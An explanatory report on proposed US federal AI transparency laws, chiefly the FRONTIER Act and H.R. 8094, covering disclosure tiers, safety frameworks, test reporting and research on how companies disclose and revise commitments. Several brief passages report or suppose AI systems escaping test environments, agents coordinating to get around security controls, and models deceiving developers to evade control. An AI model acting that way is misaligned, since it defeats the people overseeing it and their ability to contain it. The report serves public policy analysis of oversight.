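# Transparency rules for AI safety and trustworthiness research in a US federal AI framework

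## What federal AI transparency rules are for and where they stand

Federal AI transparency rules are proposed US laws that would require AI developers, the companies that train models, to share information about how their models behave and how they manage the risks. The options are public reports, confidential reports to government, outside audits, and access or legal protection for researchers not hired by any developer. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) covers all three states' laws. The closest federal counterpart is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill from July 2026.

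The case for transparency rules starts from the fact that AI developers hold nearly all the evidence about their models' safety. A developer has the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output), training data records, safety test results and logs of how customers use the product. It also decides who else may see them. An outsider who doubts a safety claim can usually only query the public version of the model and read what the company has posted.

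In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its cosigners complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what AI models can do or whether companies follow their own safety commitments. The claim about what models can do is too strong, because OpenAI, Google and others have adopted safety frameworks and publish some documentation of their models, as Bloomberg Government noted in *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026). The claim about safety commitments is harder to dispute, since publishing a commitment doesn't show that a company has kept it.

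A developer might report that its model never tried to break out of its test environment in 300 test runs. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, that result would put the true rate of attempts below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence (the usual shortcut is three divided by the number of runs). A company running 100,000 sessions a day could therefore see up to about 1,000 attempts a day, and its report would still be accurate. Without the number of runs, a reader could not calculate this limit. The estimate also depends on whether the monitoring software would have detected an attempt, whether anyone discarded awkward runs as faulty, and whether the company released the same model it tested. Checking any of this requires the transcripts, the monitoring code and a chance to rerun the test.

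A July 2026 release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-led the FRONTIER Act, included a statement that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had escaped its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch.

### Trustworthiness is wider than catastrophe

Escaping control is only one way for a system to be unworthy of trust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency in the Commerce Department, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide of January 2023. A trustworthy system, on NIST's account, is:

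- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Trustworthiness means the qualities that justify relying on an AI system. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base, because privacy or explainability cannot make up for a system doing its job badly. Accountability and transparency apply across the others, because people need information about the system to judge its other qualities. NIST also warns of trade-offs between these qualities. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

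The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the U.S. House of Representatives received it, deals with a much narrower category, catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations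 with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

Most failures of trustworthiness fall outside that definition. A diagnostic assistant that contributes to one avoidable death in each of 1,000 hospitals would not pose a catastrophic risk under the bill, because the deaths do not come from a single incident and misdiagnosis is not on the list. Nor would a résumé filter that marks down older applicants, or a chatbot that repeats one user's medical history to another. A reasonable defense of this narrow scope is that a short list of extreme harms gives companies a duty they can understand, and the bill would leave generally applicable laws in place to deal with much of the rest. But a law that produces evidence only about catastrophe is of little help to someone studying reliability or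 bias.

### Four audiences for the same information

A disclosure rule also has to specify who receives the information, and the federal proposals cover four audiences with quite different powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act as introduced shows how one bill would divide the information among audiences.

The public, including customers, investors and reporters, would get each larger developer's frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. They would also get a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and a redacted copy of the annual audit. People could use these documents to compare companies, notice when a company contradicts itself, and change whom they buy from or vote for. They would not see redacted material, and the bill permits redactions for trade secrets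 and several kinds of security.

Government can act on what it learns. Developers would report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Officials can also receive material that would be dangerous to publish, but because it stays confidential, outsiders have trouble telling whether the officials understood it or acted on it.

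Auditors, the outside bodies that developers engage to check their safety practices, can compare a company's statements with the records behind them. The bill would create a licensed kind of auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), which could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. An ordinary compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while an IVO would check whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Because the bill limits them to these questions, neither would have a reason under it to examine the résumé filter.

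Independent researchers are academics, nonprofits, journalists and others who study a model without being hired by its developer. They choose their own questions and can publish their methods so that rival researchers can challenge them. They are the most likely to check whether a model gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English, because it is no one else's job to check. Trahan's summary of the July bill doesn't mention giving them any more access than the public would have.

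More disclosure would not settle every dispute, because people also have to agree on how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this objection in June to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It argued that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all rested on methods that do not yet exist. The objection is more about the order of steps than the aims. It also strengthens the case for the fourth audience, since academics and nonprofits have built many of the tests that developers now cite.

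### Federal proposals from December 2025 to October 2026

Federal work on AI transparency rules grew out of a dispute over state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state laws that could hinder AI innovation and to work with Congress on a national policy. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot replace a state statute with a federal standard, so the administration needed legislation to do that.

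The White House sent Congress its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026. GovCIO's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers* lists its seven priorities: protecting children, strengthening communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce training, and a national standard that would override burdensome state laws. The White House wanted existing agencies to oversee AI, with no new regulator. It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Nothing in GovCIO's list would require developers to disclose safety evidence. The research items concern access to federal data and the effect of AI on jobs.

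Days later, on 26 March, Reps. Don Beyer (D-Va.), Mike Lawler (R-N.Y.) and Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.) unveiled H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. The bill is almost entirely about disclosure. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), working with the Commerce Department, NIST and the White House science office, to set disclosure requirements for the largest models. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce", but that people could have "some insight into how they're being trained and how they're being tested".

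The industry group TechNet supported federal transparency rules in general, and developers have a reason to want them, since one federal rule is easier to follow than several state ones. Two objections to H.R. 8094 itself came from the political right and center-right. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, thought companies might distrust rulemaking by an agency accused of politicization. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation thought the bill was designed more to enable lawsuits than to inform people. His concern has some basis, because several developers are defending copyright suits over their training data and a mandatory description of that data would help the plaintiffs, though people who side with the plaintiffs may not count that against the bill.

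On 4 June, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) released a much larger text, a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that displaced state AI laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan. The draft came within weeks of both the Illinois legislature's vote for its frontier safety bill and a White House executive order on AI security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

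The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows how far the draft ranged. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish a safety framework and retain a licensed IVO. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models and develops standards, would gain a basis in statute and an authorization of $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The draft also had a good deal in it for people who do research:

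- a statutory footing for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and training
- a testbed program linking national laboratories with public and private bodies to develop reproducible evaluations
- a NIST pilot to design a standard template for documenting models
- prize competitions, with interpretability and explainability among the priority areas

In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate model development for three years. No one formally introduced the draft, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) confirmed in December.

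Instead, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists six sponsors, three from each party, and a referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. One commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though one with real enforcement power. Outside researchers would have gained more from the abandoned titles than from the one that became a bill. Trahan's summary of the bill includes no research resource, testbeds, documentation template or prizes, and it also lacks the draft's whistleblower protections.

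Rep. Suhas Subramanyam (D-Va.), one of the six, wanted a committee to mark up the bill (amend it and vote on it) in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, he also wanted to add language on containing AI systems, Kelley reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). A lawyer told Newsweek that in the incident, hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. In September, LegiScan still listed only the bill's introduction and referral.

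On 13 September, Sen. Adam Schiff (D-Calif.) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies should be mandatory across the industry (Schiff, 2026). In a letter three days later, ARI's coalition asked for mandatory, independent audits because voluntary transparency, it argued, reaches only as far as companies allow. In October, a federal bill that Anthropic had written was leaked, and safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised changes, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

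### The November revisions and the new Congress

Two House proposals appeared on 19 November 2026. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, and her office said the full bill text would follow, according to the Targeted News Service notice of the release. No revised text seems to have come out by early December. Obernolte, the original lead sponsor, is not formally on the new version, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

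The other proposal was an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Jacobs, Beyer and Rep. Celeste Maloy (R-Utah). According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency from developers, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The sponsors published their discussion draft on 2 December, according to a second Targeted News Service notice. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the same week.

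Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three bills on 4 December. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws, a sharp change from the July bill. They differ over who would test models. The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave testing to independent verification organizations, and the MONITOR Act would also require developers to obtain a license before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but they consider its timetable its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

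Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November, as Bracy reported in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Unless H.R. 8094, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act pass in December, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under new numbers. The SAFE AI Act has no formal status, so it cannot lapse.

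Control of the committees will matter more than the renumbering. Trahan sits on Energy and Commerce, which had the FRONTIER Act before it, and from January her party will decide what the committee takes up. Party leaders will have many bills to choose from, because lawmakers and aides described plans for extensive legislation on AI and data centers in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

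President Trump still has his veto, and overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill he dislikes will need many Republican votes. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from an administration with a hands-off policy toward AI. That view may be out of date, or at least too simple. Since September the administration has had its own voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The administration looks likely to oppose a particular Democratic bill, but it is harder to infer from its conduct that it would oppose any federal oversight at all. The three bills have only one Republican sponsor among them so far, on the SAFE AI Act.

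### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is still the most exact published account of who would have which obligations. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Reaching that total would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Any entity that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill measures over the preceding 36 months and across a company's affiliates.

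| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published frontier AI framework; annual compliance audit; registration; reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
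| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organization |

Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, and a company must meet both the training-spending and revenue thresholds to move up. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on training but had almost no revenue would therefore stay in the bottom tier, where it would not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit, however capable its models were. Revenue is a fair guide to what compliance costs a company can afford, but a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. It is also likely to be low when a laboratory has not released its models, and outsiders know least about unreleased models.

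The Under Secretary would also review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a given level of capability takes less computing power each year. A model trained in 2029 with 5 × 10^25 operations might do everything that a frontier model of 2026 can do, yet its developer would have no obligations under the Act unless Congress amended it.

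Two more definitions determine when the reporting duties apply. A critical safety incident is any of four things: unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; loss of control of the model; or deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A developer could therefore give outside testers access to an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. This removes one excuse for keeping testers out before launch, but the definition doesn't require developers to let them in.

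## Public disclosure of safety plans, test results and training data

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, sets the rules for the two main public documents, the frontier AI framework and the transparency report. The framework contains a company's promises for all its frontier models, and the report describes what the company did for one of them, so a researcher checking either document will usually need both.

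California already has a similar rule. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it as a light-touch law whose framework requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has also enacted the RAISE Act, which imposes much the same duties. Congress can therefore see how companies have behaved under a rule like the one it is considering, and some of the evidence is discouraging.

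### The framework and its revisions

Under section 4(a), a large frontier developer would have to "write, implement, comply with" and conspicuously publish its framework. The deadline is a year after enactment or 90 days after the company reaches the size threshold, whichever is later. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July lists nine things the framework must explain, namely how the developer:

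- draws on widely accepted standards and methods
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- tests its models against those thresholds
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
- brings in third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards
- reviews the framework, and decides when a modified model needs a new report
- secures unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
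- makes sure internally that its staff follow the framework

This list sets the subjects a framework must cover, but the company would decide what to say about them. A lax capability threshold would satisfy the second item as well as a strict one. But the bill also directs the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so much would depend on those regulations. Because the company would have to "comply with" its framework, breaking a promise published there would violate federal law.

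Published safety frameworks let outsiders compare what companies promised with what they did. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the newsletter asked whether there were new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Outsiders could raise the question because the promise and the score were both public, but no independent body existed to settle it.

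The FRONTIER Act might not settle the dispute either. It counts adding a new feature to a model as a "substantial modification" only if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for such cases.

Frameworks also allow comparison between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" with no stated way to measure severity. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal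 audit.

Aviation is a demanding benchmark for a young industry, the scoring involves judgment, and a company may do more or less than its framework commits it to. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. That figure is more useful to a regulator than the median because it shows how much more specific frameworks could become using existing practices. The companies have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

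Companies often revise these documents, so section 4(b) would require a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and publish any new version. If the developer made a "material modification", meaning a significant change, it would have 30 days to publish a justification. SB 53 has the same 30-day rule.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tested how much readers learn from the companies' own explanations of such changes. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then checked whether the company had mentioned each material change in anything it published about the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

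Eight of the pairs came with an explanation of some kind, and they contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's explanation told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this commitment, or its general type, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only which commitment or type of commitment had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. In their explanations, companies failed to properly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. One of the lost commitments directly affects researchers. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause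 on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

California's justification rule doesn't seem to have helped so far. Companies' explanations failed to identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions finished before 2026, and 67 percent in the five finished afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect, and Zhu does not claim one. The coding is also a weakness, because Claude models did much of it under Zhu's direction and no other person coded the changes independently. On a small sample, two other models' codes matched Zhu's 94 percent of the time on whether a company had mentioned a change at all, but only 76 percent when they also had to separate full from partial mentions. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than any figure that counts partial mentions.

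Researchers first need to know what changed in a framework, which a justification for the change may not tell them. The FRONTIER Act could adopt Zhu's remedy by adding one sentence that has companies list each material change and its direction, or publish a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Anthropic already publishes redlines for many of its revisions. In the one revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline marked all five material changes, while the accompanying text left two of them unidentified. The bill should also require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so readers can't check its list of changes against them.

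### The transparency report and the ban on false statements

Section 4(d) would require a developer to issue a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report would give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, any substantial modification and a way to contact the developer. On catastrophic risk, the developer would report each assessment it carried out under its framework, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and any other steps it took under the framework.

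Even the basic items would help researchers. Someone testing whether a model gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English would start from the languages the developer claims to support, and would need the release date to know which model the results describe. The risk assessments would let researchers follow a dangerous capability from one model to the next, and compare a company's decision to release a model with the evidence it had at the time. Information about third parties would show how often people outside the company took part in testing.

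The bill's disclosure rules have a few gaps. The bill requires developers to report risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", but a developer in the bottom tier doesn't need a framework, so it could publish a transparency report with the risk part empty. A developer could also postpone publishing the report for a deployment that is confidential for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary.

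Models that a company uses only internally would not trigger a public report, because internal use does not count as deployment. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of those models too, in public documents or private reports to regulators.

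The bill would require "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the subsection describes a report and no summaries, so it is unclear what must be machine-readable. If the rule covers the whole report, a researcher could write a program to collect every company's results into one dataset and check for later edits. If it covers less, the researcher may have to copy numbers out of PDFs.

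Section 4(e) would forbid a developer from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in a transparency report, on any subject the report must cover. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban on false impressions is the valuable part, because it could cover a report that misleads even though each number in it is accurate. For example, a company might run 320 escape tests, discard the 20 in which its model tried to escape, and report no attempts in 300 runs.

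The ban applies only to the transparency report, so a misleading justification for weakening a framework would not violate it. It also can do little about vagueness. A company that wrote only that it had tested extensively and found the risk acceptable would have said almost nothing that a court could find false. Under SB 53, too, misleading disclosures may bring civil liability, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

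### What H.R. 8094 would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, would cover much more of what makes a system trustworthy. The FTC would have a year to write the disclosure rules. They would apply to general-purpose models, typically with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that meet any one of four criteria: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10^26 training operations, or strong performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk to areas such as security, civil rights or public health. The bill could therefore cover a popular model that is well below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. It would exempt fully open-source models but does not define the term.

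The table compares the public disclosure rules in the two bills with those in the two state laws. The state columns are based mainly on information from the Future of Privacy Forum, which found that the June discussion draft's requirements for frameworks and reports closely matched California's and New York's. The July bill kept nearly the same requirements.

| Public disclosure | FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | H.R. 8094 (bill) | California SB 53 (law) | New York RAISE Act (law) |
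|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk framework | Yes, large developers | No | Yes, large developers | Yes, large developers |
| Release date, languages and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Yes | Partly, through benchmarks | Yes | Yes |
| Extent of third-party testing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known limitations of the model | No | Yes | No | No |
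| Performance on standard benchmarks | No | Yes | No | No |
| Precautions in high-risk uses | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sources and makeup of training data | No | Yes | No; AB 2013 covers it | No |
| Computing power for training and operation | No | Yes | No | No |

H.R. 8094's list of high-risk uses includes health questions, weapons, cybersecurity, elections, law enforcement, lending, housing, education, hiring, public services, and information about children and older people. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes Beyer on harms of this kind, such as rejected loan applications and faulty medical decisions. A researcher could use the disclosures to pick a claimed precaution and test it, for example by sending a model matched résumés that differ only in the applicant's age. The company might not have to publish such a test, because the bill would require performance on "public or industry standard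 benchmarks" and a description of precautions, but not an error rate for each use.

The figures on computing power would help researchers estimate energy use and study how capability grows with computing power. They would also let outsiders check whether a model had crossed the 10^26 threshold that triggers duties under either bill. However, the figure for one finished model would understate the total computing power used, because developers train many versions and release few of them.

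A disclosure rule has to be most specific about its purpose when it covers training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates documentation about data from access to it. Documentation covers things such as sources, licenses, and whether the data contain personal information. Access can mean all of the data, a sample of it, or a tool that checks whether a given document was in the training set.

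A researcher could use the documentation that H.R. 8094 would require to study whether a model performs worse in languages or for groups that its training data barely cover. The researcher would need more than documentation, at least the yes-or-no tool, to find out whether a benchmark's questions had been in the training data, which would make a high score meaningless.

California's AB 2013, which took effect this year, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The bill originally required "a description". After industry groups objected that the bill was vague, hard to comply with and a threat to trade secrets, legislators changed the wording to "a high-level summary" and let companies give general ranges for the number of data points.

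Shen and colleagues compared what three developers then posted. OpenAI published a short document listing broad types of source, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google published a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, but acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's document was the most detailed and tried to address every item in the law. Even so, Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change training practices. xAI sued to block the law.

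The variation between the three documents suggests that the wording of AB 2013 let each company decide how much detail to give. H.R. 8094 would require "a sufficiently detailed summary" of data sources and "a broad description" of the data's size and makeup. Disclosures under it could well vary as much unless the FTC defined those phrases tightly.

A second problem is that providers may not comply with disclosure rules. EU law requires them to publish summaries of their training data, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found 20 missing. It found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax.

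### Whether an outsider could reproduce a test result

The FRONTIER Act would require the "results" of each risk assessment, but a result alone is hard to use. For example, a developer might report that its model scored 40 percent on a 100-question test of laboratory know-how relevant to biological weapons. With so few questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a rival model's score of 47 percent would not show that it was more capable.

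The score also depends on the safeguards. If safety filters made the model refuse half the questions, and the graders marked each refusal as wrong, the same model without filters might score 80 percent. Someone who stole the weights or found a way around the filters would get the model that scores 80 percent. A regulator would want both scores, since the difference measures the safeguards' effect.

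Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools or repeated attempts. For example, a model that answers a question correctly one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting it right at least once in ten independent tries. The developer could honestly report either 10 percent or 65 percent, depending on the method it chose.

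McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what a report should contain for readers to judge a test like this. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Among other things, the checklist asks for:

- the exact model version, and which safeguards were active
- the elicitation methods
- the number and type of questions, with an example
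- how people or models graded the answers, and how well graders agreed
- the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score
- a human score for comparison, or a reason for not having one
- what result would have shown that the model was dangerous, or that it wasn't

Section 4(d) includes none of this, and companies do not reliably volunteer it. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a published biology benchmark, with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. OpenAI had a good reason for the change, which was to make the test harder and more realistic, but an outsider who ran the published version could not compare the result with OpenAI's.

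Two similarly named proposals add to the list. *EvalCards* (2025) criticizes model cards, the usual format for documenting a model, for not requiring developers to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring settings used to measure it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses selective reporting by asking whether the developer tested a different version from the one it released and whether it ran evaluations it never reported. It also suggests that developers who want to keep a test plan private publish a cryptographic hash of it, a kind of digital fingerprint. If they later released the plan, anyone could confirm that they had not changed it after seeing the results.

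These proposals cover only reporting, so a report could follow all of them and still describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed report may not let outsiders repeat a test that used a private model or private questions. Some details, such as a worked example of a dangerous answer, should not be public. For those, they suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

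Section 3(e) of the FRONTIER Act could fix much of this. It says the Under Secretary "may" issue regulations on the approaches, formats and procedures for reports. The Under Secretary could use that power to require something like the STREAM checklist without going back to Congress, but could also leave the matter to the companies. If Congress wants reports that researchers can compare, it would be safer to change "may" to "shall" and name the minimum contents: the model version, prompts, scoring, number of runs, elicitation effort, and results with and without safeguards.

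### How much companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest measurement of current practice. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from data sources to the effects of a model after release. The research team asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information itself for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

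Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

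The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline, because the 2025 edition changed the indicators and added companies that had never taken part, including xAI. Still, Meta's score dropped by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used in training, but it did not do so in 2025.

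Two of the findings are relevant to the bills. First, companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. H.R. 8094 would address training data and computing power, but the FRONTIER Act would address none of these topics. Second, most companies published many evaluations but often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

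All the scores predate SB 53, so they show what companies disclosed when disclosure was mostly voluntary, not what the law has changed.

### Does mandatory disclosure become a formality?

Considerable evidence supports critics of disclosure rules. Companies have met AB 2013's requirements with a few general paragraphs, and have explained changes to their frameworks without identifying most of those changes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the more demanding ones failed. A federal law modeled on the state laws might mainly require companies to keep doing what they already do.

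Such a law could also encourage companies to write vaguer documents. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that promised to stop training at a certain threshold but continued could face daily penalties, while one that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would face none. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development, even before any of these duties took effect. Shen and colleagues add that even accurate disclosure may change nothing if no one checks it or acts on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

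Public disclosure is useful partly because most of the readers who matter are specialists. Few people will read a framework before using a chatbot, just as few read a company's accounts before buying its products, but a single researcher who does read it can tell everyone else, as Zhu did. A mandate also has the most effect on the companies that now disclose least. xAI published no explanation for any of the four framework revisions that Zhu traced, and a federal rule would at least have required it to justify the significant ones.

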